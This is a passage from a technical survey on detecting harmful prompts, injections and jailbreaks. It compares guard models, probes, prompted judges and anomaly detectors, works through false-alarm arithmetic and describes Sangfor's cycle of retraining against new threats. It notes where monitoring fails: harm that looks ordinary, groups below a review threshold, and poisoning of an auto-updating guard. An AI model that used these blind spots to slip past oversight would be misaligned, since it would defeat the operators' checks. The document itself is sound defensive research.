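The judge's results also depended on how Fomin worded its instructions. Across four wordings, its recall on injections in external material ranged from 11% to 93%, and its false-positive rate from 0.5% to 18.9%. An operator would need labelled examples of the new harm to know which wording to use.

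Fomin describes another method in the study, Latent Prototype Moderation, as training-free. The method compares a text's distance from the average malicious text with its distance from the average harmless one. But calculating the malicious average requires labelled malicious texts, so the method is a simple trained classifier. Its accuracy on left-out datasets was 76.0%, compared with 81.8% for the probe. It flagged a smaller share of Enron emails than the probe, by about 10 percentage points, but missed many more injections.

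An operator also has to consider delay. In their survey *SoK*, Wang and colleagues propose comparing all kinds of detector by the attacks they let through, the harmless queries they flag, and the computing resources they need. They define the extra delay as

T(detector and model) − T(model alone),

where T is the average response time. They also distinguish attacks that pass the detector from attacks that succeed, because the model may refuse a request that the detector missed. This distinction matters for Karne's results, since a detector that only catches requests the model would refuse anyway adds little protection.

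A detector's delay depends more on its size and how many runs it needs than on whether it learned from labels. In Islam and Surdeanu's comparison, their own 86-million-parameter classifier took about 8 milliseconds per prompt, while the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 took 59 milliseconds. Among training-free detectors, measuring first-token confidence adds almost no time, while re-triggering a refusal can take dozens of extra runs.

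None of these comparisons on left-out data includes a subset scan, and only Llorente-Saguer's includes detectors built from harmless texts alone. A fuller test would leave each harmful source out of the classifier's training data, and each harmless source out of both the training data and the reference set. It would then compare recall at the same false-positive rate. Leaving out harmless sources is particularly important because one-class detectors may flag new harmless texts as readily as harmful ones.

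Such a test would also need many harmful texts. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) tested detectors on nine datasets kept out of training, which contained 10,327 harmless prompts but only 376 malicious ones. With 376 malicious prompts, overall recall can be estimated to within about five percentage points. If those prompts were divided equally among ten topics, the margin for each topic would be about 16 points.

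## False alarms when harm is rare, and decisions about batches

Test sets usually contain a much larger share of harmful text than real traffic does. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of detectors of attacks on AI agents. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none varied that share. If only 0.1% of an operator's traffic is harmful, most of a good detector's flags may be false alarms.

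### A million messages

Suppose a platform handles a million messages, 1,000 of them harmful, and sets its detector to a false-positive rate of 1%. The detector then raises 9,990 false alarms on the 999,000 harmless messages. The next table applies the true-positive rates from Llorente-Saguer's April study to this traffic.

| Detector | Harmful messages caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
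| WildGuard | 996 | 9,990 | 9.1% |
| Direction trained on 100 examples per class | 797 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| Detectors without labelled harmful examples | Fewer than 50 | 9,990 | Below 0.5% |

Even with WildGuard, ten out of eleven flags are wrong. Catching the last four harmful messages would barely change this, so the platform can improve precision only by reducing false alarms. To reach a precision P with prevalence π and true-positive rate TPR, it needs a false-positive rate of

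FPR = TPR × π/(1 − π) × (1 − P)/P.

If 1,000 in a million messages are harmful and a detector catches 80% of them, it can wrongly flag at most about 0.08% of harmless messages to reach 50% precision. That gives about 800 false alarms alongside 800 correct ones. For 90% precision, the limit is about 0.009%.

Checking only the riskiest traffic also helps. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends this because it raises the prevalence of harm among the cases checked. If a tenth of the messages contained 800 of the 1,000 harmful ones, a detector with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% would have a precision of 39% on that tenth, compared with 7.4% on all messages. But it would catch only 640 harmful messages instead of 800. Its false-positive rate would probably also rise, because harmless messages in the risky tenth are likely to resemble harmful ones.

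### Why AUROC hides the difference

AUROC is also the area under a curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, from 0% to 100%. False-positive rates below 1% take up a hundredth of the curve's width, so two detectors that perform identically at all higher rates can differ by at most 0.01 in AUROC, even if one catches every harmful text at rates below 1% and the other catches none.

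In Llorente-Saguer's tests, ShieldGemma's AUROC was only 0.04 below that of the optimised direction, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it would catch 304 of the platform's 1,000 harmful messages, while the direction would catch 797. He recommends always reporting the detection rate at a low false-positive rate alongside AUROC.

Abbasi and colleagues found that both kinds of detector would raise mostly false alarms when harm is rare. One of their trained classifiers had an AUROC of 0.879, but at a prevalence of 2% it would raise 12.2 false alarms for every correct one, a precision of 7.6%. They also tested AlignmentCheck, which prompts a general language model to judge whether an agent's actions serve the user's request. On a different benchmark, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, it had an AUROC of 0.930, but its precision at the same prevalence would be 9.6%.

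### Data for setting the threshold

Every detector needs harmless texts to set or check its threshold, whether or not it learned from harmful ones. This includes guard models that answer only "safe" or "unsafe". *TWGuard* (2026) points out that such models apply a fixed threshold, but an operator can choose a different one by using the probability of the "unsafe" answer as a score.

Suppose an operator tests a detector on 3,000 randomly chosen harmless messages and it flags none. If the false-positive rate is p, the chance of no flags is (1 − p)^3000, which is 5% when p is about 0.1%. The operator can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. With n harmless messages and no flags, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/n, so a limit of 0.08% requires about 3,750 messages and 0.01% requires about 30,000.

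Measuring a detector's false-alarm rate takes more data than showing that it is below a limit. At a true rate of 0.08%, 12,500 harmless messages would produce about ten false alarms, and ten false alarms are consistent with any rate from about 0.04% to 0.15%. The operator only has to check the messages the detector flags, though, because when harm is this rare, nearly every message is harmless.

A small test can make a detector look much better than it is. *SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026), a study commissioned by the software company ImproveIT Solutions, tested a commercial detector on six kinds of harm, including romance scams and bullying. In three categories, the detector flagged none of the harmless English messages. But each category had only about 116 such messages, so the true false-positive rate could be as high as 3.2%. On the platform with a million messages, that rate would mean about 32,000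 false alarms.

The choice of harmless messages matters as much as their number. Tuzhykov's detector flagged 5.8% of the harmless messages made by minimally editing harmful ones, but none of 99 unrelated everyday messages. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers for chemical weapons flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in the MMLU benchmark and 26% of those in the harder GPQA. If 10,000 of the platform's million messages were like the GPQA questions, they alone would cause about 2,600 false alarms, more than three times the 800 that a precision of 50% allows. An operator should therefore set the threshold on a random sample of its own traffic.

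The threshold may also stop working when the underlying model changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines probes that keep their old threshold after an update, and counts a probe as damaged if its false positive rate at least doubles or falls by at least half. In the example, a doubling of the false positive rate from 0.08% to 0.16% would reduce precision from 50% to 33%. After each update, the operator needs to recheck the threshold by running harmless texts through the new model.

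### Rates in deployed systems

Operators often publish the share of traffic they flag instead of a false-positive rate. When harm is rare, this share is roughly an upper limit on the false-positive rate, because some flags may be correct. Cunningham and colleagues' full system would have refused about 0.05% of queries, so its false-positive rate was at most about 0.05%, but its precision depends on how many of those queries were harmful.

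Refusal rates on a public dataset can differ from those in production. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of three other versions using WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, with a target refusal rate of 0.1%. On production traffic, these versions refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of queries.

Anthropic accepts more false alarms when they affect users less. In its self-assessment system, Claude reviews a conversation after replying. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, the system has a false-positive rate of 1%. On Claude Fable 5, it found 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. If 1,000 in a million conversations were harmful and the system caught 78% of them, about 7% of the conversations it flagged would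 be harmful. Anthropic uses these flags for later review, not to block replies.

Fable 5 also has deliberately strict classifiers that act immediately. Anthropic says it gave them a larger "safety margin" than those of earlier models, so they block more harmless requests. In biology, Anthropic expected many false positives but accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" moved a user to a less capable model, although Fable 5 answered the question normally soon afterwards.

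According to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions would trigger such a switch. This figure is not comparable with the 0.05%, which is a share of queries rather than sessions. If each harmless message had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, a session of 50 messages would have a 4.9% chance of at least one.

### Combining evidence from many messages

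So far, the detector has classified each message as harmful or harmless. An operator may instead want to know whether a batch of messages contains a harmful pattern. A batch can provide strong evidence of this even if each message provides very little.

Suppose a detector's scores follow a normal distribution and harmful messages score half a standard deviation higher than harmless ones on average. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector catches only 3.4% of harmful messages. On the platform, it would flag about 10,000 messages, and 34 of them would be harmful.

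Suppose that all 1,000 harmful messages come from ten accounts that sent 100 each, and that 9,990 harmless accounts also sent 100 each. The mean of 100 scores has a standard error of 1/√100, or 0.1 standard deviations, so a harmful account's mean lies five standard errors above the harmless average. If the platform flags accounts more than 3.5 standard errors above that average, it can expect to catch about nine of the ten harmful accounts and wrongly flag two or three harmless ones. Precision is about 80%, compared with 0.3% for single messages.

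The benefit depends on how concentrated the harmful messages are. If a share f of an account's n messages is harmful and each harmful message's score is shifted by δ standard deviations, the account's mean score shifts by fδ√n standard errors. With δ = 0.5 and 100 messages, the shift is five standard errors if all the messages are harmful but only one if 20 are, and the platform would almost never flag the account with 20.

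The calculation also assumes that scores from the same harmless account vary independently. But a person who writes in a rare dialect does so in every message. If the detector scores that dialect slightly higher, averaging 100 messages makes this harmless person stand out as clearly as a harmful account. Even a correlation of 0.05 between scores from the same account would raise the standard error from 0.1 to 0.24, leaving harmful accounts only about two standard errors from the average.

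### The cost of not knowing the group

In the account example, the platform knows which messages belong together. A subset scan has to find the group, and the highest-scoring of many possible groups will look unusual even if every message is harmless.

If all 10,000 messages in a batch are harmless, the 100 with the highest scores will still have a mean about 2.7 standard deviations above average. For a group of 100 chosen in advance, that would be 27 standard errors, compared with five for a truly harmful account. If 100 of the messages were harmful, with the same shift of half a standard deviation, only about three of them would be among the top 100, so the mean of the top 100 would hardly change.

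A subset scan has more information than this simple search, because it looks for texts that deviate at the same nodes, but choosing the nodes also raises scores by chance. To make the comparison with harmless batches that McFowland and colleagues suggest, an operator can scan R harmless batches of the same size with the same settings and calculate

p = (1 + number of harmless batches with at least the same score) / (1 + R).

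With 99 harmless batches, the lowest possible p-value is 1%. If each batch has 800 different texts, this takes 79,200 harmless texts, about 53 times as many as Rateike and colleagues had in their reference set for false statements. A detector that needs no labelled harmful examples may therefore need a lot of harmless text before its group scores can support a decision.

The operator can use more computation to need fewer texts. It can combine the 1,500 reference texts with the 800 test texts, repeatedly draw 800 at random as an artificial test batch, and scan each batch against the remaining 1,500. If the real test batch comes from the same source as the reference set, its score should be similar to those of the artificial batches. A low p-value would show that the test batch differs from the reference set, but a new harmless topic could be the cause.

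Rateike and colleagues did not calibrate their group scores on entirely harmless batches, and they report no significance level for the highest-scoring group. Their results therefore show how well the scan picks out anomalous sentences from batches known to contain some, but not how often it would falsely flag a harmless batch.

This weakens their claim that the method can show the presence of anomalies, though not their absence. The scan returns a group from every batch, so an uncalibrated result cannot show either. The researchers needed labels to tell that scanLR did no better than chance on stereotypes at 10% prevalence. Their proposal to stop searching when the score drops has a similar weakness, because the scores before the drop may also be due to chance. With calibration, the operator could stop when the score falls within the range that harmless batches produce.

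Their lowest prevalence, 10%, was also 100 times the platform's. If the platform's harmful messages were spread at random, about 45% of batches of 800 would contain none and another 36% would contain exactly one, so about four in five batches would have no group of harmful messages to find.

### Which decisions suit batches

A platform that blocks messages or replies before delivery needs a verdict on each one. It cannot wait for a batch to fill, and it should not block a harmless message because of the others that arrived with it. Trained classifiers, one-class detectors with a fixed reference set and prompted judges can all give such a verdict, but a subset scan cannot.

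Reviewing an account suits a batch decision because its messages have a known sender and the review can happen later. In the earlier example, the flagged accounts contain about 1,200 messages, about 930 of them harmful. Compared with flagging single messages, reviewers would read about an eighth as many messages and find 27 times as many harmful ones. They would still need to read the messages before punishing anyone, since an account may stand out for its dialect or subject.

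A day's traffic is a less natural group. If 0.1% of a million messages are harmful and each harmful message is shifted by half a standard deviation, the day's mean shifts by only half a standard error, and ordinary changes in topic could easily hide this. A scan is more likely to detect harm if many users send variants of the same new attack, because those messages may deviate at the same nodes. The operator can make the search easier by first grouping messages by account, time or similarity.

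An audit of a model also concerns a group of texts, but auditors usually know which texts are harmful, so they can compare them directly with the harmless ones without searching for a subset. A subset scan is more useful when auditors suspect that a collection contains a harmful pattern but do not know what the pattern is or which texts share it. They then need enough harmless text, or enough computation, to calibrate the group score.

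## Which detector suits which supply of data

The best choice of detector depends mainly on whether the operator can describe the harm and how many examples of it are available.

### No harmful examples and an unknown harm

Suppose a company suspects that some users are misusing its chatbot in a new way but doesn't know how. It cannot write a policy for this harm, label examples of it or generate training data. It can still use a subset scan or a one-class detector to look for texts that differ from harmless ones.

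The evidence supports using these detectors to select texts for people to read, but not to block messages. One-class detectors did fairly well on larger models, but most of their flags would still be false alarms when harm is rare. A subset scan may do better if many users send variants of the same attack, because it combines weak evidence from many texts.

The reference texts should date from before the suspected misuse began, because a new attack that is common in the reference set would no longer look unusual. Unsupervised methods rely on anomalies being rare. In *ADBench*, their median AUROC fell by 16% when the data contained six copies of each anomaly.

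Choosing a method is difficult without labels, because the best one depends on the kind of anomaly, which a company may not know in advance. None of the 14 unsupervised methods in *ADBench* was significantly better than all the others across its 57 datasets. The method that was best at finding points unlike their close neighbours did poorly on groups of similar anomalies.

A reasonable starting point for text is to turn each passage into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the whole passage) and apply a conventional anomaly detector to the embeddings. This two-step approach did better than detectors that learn directly from the text in *NLP-ADBench* (2024), which compared 19 algorithms on eight datasets. Most of those datasets came from ordinary classification tasks, so the ranking may differ for harmful text.

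The company still needs harmless texts from its own traffic, both to build the detector and to set its threshold. Running the detector takes little computation, especially if it uses activations the chatbot has already computed, and most of the running cost is reviewers' time. The most likely failure is that the new harm looks like ordinary text and never reaches a reviewer.

### A written policy but no examples

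Once someone can describe the harm, a prompted judge or a guard model that reads a policy is the better choice, and you can use either as soon as the policy is written. In the Bluesky test, just over half the posts that the best judge flagged were harmful. That is good enough to select posts for review, but automatic removal would delete almost as many harmless posts as harmful ones.

The main drawback is cost, which would run into millions of dollars for a platform as large as Bluesky. With that much traffic, it may be cheaper to have a language model generate training data from the policy and then train a small classifier. Anthropic trained its classifiers for chemical weapons this way, and they also stopped more jailbreaks than prompted judges did.

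The operator still needs labelled texts for testing, because a judge can misapply a policy that seems clear to the people who wrote it, and the judge's recall can depend heavily on how the instructions are worded.

### Ten to a hundred examples

With 50 to 100 harmful examples and as many harmless ones, a probe is a strong option. In Llorente-Saguer's April study, probes trained on this many examples did far better than detectors built without any. Probes also add almost no computation. With only about ten examples, the operator can fine-tune an existing guard model on generated variants of those examples, as Peng and colleagues did for new jailbreak styles.

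An operator has to keep some of its examples for testing. With 100 harmful texts, it might train on 50 and use the other 50 to estimate recall.

Semi-supervised anomaly detection fits the detector mainly to unlabelled texts and uses a few labelled anomalies to adjust it. Deep SAD, the method in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, extends Deep SVDD, which scores a text by its distance d from a centre. Training minimises a sum in which each unlabelled text contributes d² and each labelled anomaly contributes a multiple of 1/d².

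Training therefore moves unlabelled texts towards the centre and labelled anomalies away from it. If the multiple is 1, a labelled anomaly adds 4 to the sum at a distance of 0.5, but only 0.25 at a distance of 2. Any harmful texts among the unlabelled ones are also pulled towards the centre, but a few labelled examples of the same kind can counteract this.

*ADBench* provided early evidence in 2022 that detectors trained with a few labelled anomalies can outperform those trained with none. Its datasets cover fields such as medicine and finance, with some images and texts. When the researchers labelled 1% of the anomalies in the training data, most semi-supervised methods outperformed the best unsupervised one. Most ordinary classifiers needed 10% to do the same.

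| Anomalies labelled | Median AUROC, semi-supervised | Median AUROC, ordinary classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.756 | 0.608 |
| 5% | 0.810 | 0.727 |

The 1% is a share of the anomalies, so the number of labelled examples depends on how many anomalies the training set contains. It means three or four labels in a set with 350 anomalies and 350 labels in a set with 35,000.

Yao and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with newer methods and reported separate results for text. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across recall levels. About 5% of the texts were anomalies, so random scores would give an area of about 0.05. With 1% of anomalies labelled, the two best methods reached 0.278 and 0.272, compared with a median of 0.093 for unsupervised methods. With 10% labelled, the best result was 0.513.

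The comparison is somewhat biased towards the labelled methods, because it uses the best of them but only a typical unsupervised method. However, with 1% of anomalies labelled, 14 of the 16 methods in the table of labelled results beat the median of the unsupervised methods. The anomalies were texts from a different class, such as news on another topic, so detecting harmful texts may take more or fewer labels.

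*Anomaly Detection in Human Language via Meta-Learning* (2025) uses meta-learning, which trains a model on a range of related tasks so that it can learn a new one from few examples. The paper reports better detection with as few as five to ten labelled anomalies. An operator who adopts this approach may need few examples of the new harm, but labelled data for the other tasks must already exist.

A few labels also help more when the anomalies resemble one another. *ADBench* tested four types of artificial anomaly. When the anomalies formed clusters, methods that used labels did better than the best unsupervised method, because a few examples showed what the rest were like. For the other three types, most methods that used labels did worse than the unsupervised method best suited to that type. Ten labelled prompts written from one jailbreak template may therefore be enough to detect others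 written from it, whereas ten unrelated harmful texts may be little help in detecting the next one.

### When labelled examples make detection worse

Training on labelled anomalies can reduce a detector's recall on other kinds of anomaly. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, compared detectors trained only on normal data with versions also trained on one class of labelled anomalies. They set thresholds so that both versions had the same false-positive rate, then measured recall on each class of anomaly.

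In one experiment, pictures of tops were normal and pictures of shirts were the labelled anomalies. The labels greatly improved detection of similar clothes, such as pullovers, but recall on items unlike shirts, such as boots, stayed about the same or fell considerably. The effect was stronger in data on the misuse of radio frequencies. Recall on the labelled kind of misuse and a similar one rose from almost zero to more than 93%, while recall on two dissimilar kinds fell by more than 50%.

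The damage occurred mainly when the labelled anomalies resembled normal data. Learning to tell shirts from tops requires a large change in how the detector scores pictures, which can lower the scores of other anomalies. When Ye and colleagues used trainers as the labelled anomalies instead, recall on trainers, sandals, boots and bags rose to at least 80%, and recall on other items changed little. Labelling both shirts and trainers helped with most classes, but recall on trousers still fell.

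Harm detectors could have the same problem, although the study includes no text. Operators often collect examples that an existing detector missed, and these are likely to resemble harmless messages. A detector retrained on them could become worse at finding other, more obvious kinds of harm.

An ordinary classifier can also fail on unfamiliar anomalies if it learns only to separate the known ones from normal data. In a medical example from *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a classifier trained on healthy patients and patients with high blood pressure may label someone with very low blood pressure as healthy, because low readings are rare among healthy patients but even rarer among those with high blood pressure.

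Their remedy is to add synthetic anomalies, points spread evenly over the whole range of possible inputs. If h(x) is the density of the known anomalies and a share s of the training anomalies is real, the classifier learns from a combined density of

s·h(x) + (1 − s),

where 1 is the density of the evenly spread points. Suppose harmless texts have a density of 0.01 in some region and known harmful texts have a density of 0.001. The harmful-to-harmless ratio is 0.1, so the classifier would probably accept a text there. If half the training anomalies are synthetic, the combined density is 0.5005 and the ratio is about 50, so the classifier would flag it.

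Lau and colleagues tested training with synthetic anomalies on five datasets, one of which contained harmful text. It improved an ordinary neural network's detection of 19 of the 24 kinds of anomaly that were absent from the training data. In network traffic, the area under the precision-recall curve for one unfamiliar attack rose from 0.35 to 0.79. Random scores would have given 0.43, so the classifier did worse than chance without the synthetic anomalies.

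This method again relies on the assumption that rare texts are harmful, so it risks false alarms on rare dialects and new topics. Too many synthetic anomalies can also weaken what the classifier learns from the real ones. Lau and colleagues found that the method had little or no benefit for one type of network, which includes Deep SAD.

A simpler precaution is to keep the old detector running alongside the new one and review any text that either flags. This produces more false alarms, but reviewers still see harms that only the old detector finds.

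### Thousands of examples and a stable policy

When thousands of labelled examples are available, the evidence favours a fine-tuned guard model or a probe trained on a large dataset. In the April study, WildGuard caught nearly every plainly worded harmful prompt at a low false-positive rate, while the detectors that used no labelled harmful examples missed almost all of them.

Specialised anomaly detectors are generally less useful at this point. In *ADBench*, semi-supervised methods and ordinary classifiers performed about equally well when most anomalies were labelled. Yao and colleagues conclude that specialised methods lead only when labels are extremely scarce, but their own text results fit this less well. With every anomaly labelled, the best specialised method scored 0.741 and the best of four ordinary classifiers scored 0.686. None of these was a fine-tuned language model, so the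 result does not show that an anomaly detector would beat a guard model.

Occasional labelling mistakes do not cancel out this advantage. *ADBench* reversed 5% of the labels, and the median AUROC fell by less than 2%. Yao and colleagues found that, in tabular data, labelling normal items as anomalies generally did more damage than labelling anomalies as normal. An operator with limited time to check labels should therefore start with the texts labelled harmful.

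Running costs depend mainly on the detector's size. The most likely failure is a drop in recall when the source or wording of harmful texts changes, so the operator needs a supply of recent examples.

A trained classifier needs a stable policy because every training label depends on it. If the operator decides to allow political messages that it used to block, a classifier trained on the old labels will learn the wrong rule. A prompted judge needs only a new sentence in its instructions, so it may be better for policies that change every few weeks, even if it is less accurate.

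| Situation | Detector | Data still needed | Running cost | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown harm, no examples | One-class detector or subset scan, with human review | Harmless texts from the operator's own traffic | Little computation, much reviewing | Misses harm that looks ordinary |
| Written policy, no examples | Prompted judge or guard model that reads the policy | Labelled texts for testing | A language-model run for every text | Misapplies the policy |
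| 10 to 100 examples | Probe, or guard model fine-tuned on generated variants | Harmless texts, and harmful ones kept for testing | Very low for a probe | Misses harms unlike the examples |
| Thousands of examples, stable policy | Fine-tuned guard model or probe | Recent texts from new sources | About 0.1% to 25% of the protected model's computation | Recall falls when sources or wording change |

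### A cycle of search, labelling and retraining

Operators can move from the first row of the table to the last by using one detector to find examples for another. An unsupervised search picks out unusual texts, people label them, and engineers retrain a classifier on the labels. Engineers also add the labelled texts to the reference data, so that the next search picks out different kinds of text.

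The search saves labelling work by raising the share of harmful texts among those that people read. If 0.1% of all messages are harmful, but 2% of those returned by the search are, reviewers will find about one harmful message in 1,000 random messages and about 20 in 1,000 search results.

But the classifier then learns only about harms that the search can find. The labelled examples may be unrepresentative in the way Ye and colleagues describe, and the search will keep missing harmful texts that look ordinary. User complaints and random samples can reveal some of the texts it misses.

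Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, has run a version of this cycle since April 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes how the company monitors the traffic that passes through its guard model, which has 1.7 billion parameters. The system turns each conversation into an embedding φ(x) and calculates a novelty score

s(x) = (1/10) Σ (1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))),

where the sum covers the ten most similar conversations x′ in the guard model's training data. The cosine is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction. If a conversation has an average cosine of 0.6 with its ten closest matches, its score is 0.4.

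The system scores each training conversation against the others and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores. If live traffic resembled the training data exactly, about 1% of it would exceed the threshold, or 10,000 conversations in a million. The system groups these conversations by similarity and passes a group to Sangfor's security team only if it contains at least 30 conversations. This spares the team from reviewing many isolated unusual conversations, but a harm that appears in only 20 conversations will not reach them this way.

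The reference set for this search contains both harmful and harmless conversations. A high score therefore means that a conversation is unlike anything the guard model has learned from, so the model's verdict may be unreliable. A threat similar to examples the model has already learned from would get a low score.

The security team decides whether each group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in traffic or noise. The team describes any new harm, and language models use the description and the group's conversations to generate about 4,000 harmful and harmless texts. Another component checks the texts' labels using instructions based on the team's description. For gambling, these instructions distinguish advice on how to gamble from academic discussion and warnings against it.

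The system then has the guard model classify each generated text eight times. For training, it keeps all the texts that the model gets wrong at least once or is unsure about, along with some of the easy ones. In the gambling update, training on 2,740 selected texts gave an F1 of 98.6%, slightly higher than the 97.3% from all 4,000. Training on only the difficult texts gave 90.1%.

The next table shows F1 for six new threats in Sangfor's tests, before any updates and after the update for each threat. The last column gives AdaptiveGuard's results. AdaptiveGuard is a system that retrains itself when it detects unusual inputs.

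| Threat | Sangfor, original | Sangfor, updated | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7% | 96.7% | 93.6% |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6% | 99.0% | 18.8% |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0% | 99.2% | 70.1% |
| Help with gambling | 52.4% | 98.6% | 86.4% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 84.1% | 98.4% | 94.5% |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 58.0% | 97.0% | 92.5% |

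The updates corrected different kinds of error. The gambling update raised recall from 43% to 99% and cut the false-positive rate from 18% to 1.5%. For role-play, the original model already caught 97% of harmful requests but also flagged 67% of harmless ones, and the update cut that false-positive rate to 1.7%. On six general safety benchmarks, the final model scored no more than 0.3 percentage points below the original.

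Each update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the company's manual process. Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data because the language models that generate its examples were weak in that language. The security team then took over.

The company ran these tests itself, mostly on its own traffic. They measure the whole process of generating data and retraining, so they do not show how many threats the novelty score found. The security team collects new jailbreak techniques from sources such as customer feedback, internal tests and online forums. The company even learns of new categories of harm mainly from customers. A bank, for example, reported gambling requests that the guard model had let through.

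AdaptiveGuard relies on unusual inputs to start an update. Its detector treated both kinds of misinformation as ordinary, so the system never retrained on them. On the other four threats, the detector marked only 20% to 60% of the relevant texts as unusual. The researchers gave AdaptiveGuard all of Sangfor's generated texts for these four threats anyway, so its scores on them are probably higher than it would have achieved alone.

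In Sangfor's system, the novelty score can direct people to a group of conversations, but it cannot establish that they are harmful. A bank may want to block requests for gambling tips that a licensed betting company may regard as normal business, though the embeddings and scores would be identical for both. Whether the requests count as harmful depends on the operator's policy, which the security team applies when it judges the group and describes the harm.

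*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a similar role for people in a system that protects AI agents. Developers or security analysts review misclassified messages and decide whether each one reflects a new user need, a change in the product or a new attack. They may then extend the list of permitted uses to cover a legitimate need, or update the list of blocked uses in response to an attack.

Sangfor also keeps the human decision for security. If 30 similar messages were enough to start an update automatically, an attacker could send harmless messages about a competitor's product and might teach the guard model to block such messages. Two hours of human work per update makes this manipulation harder.
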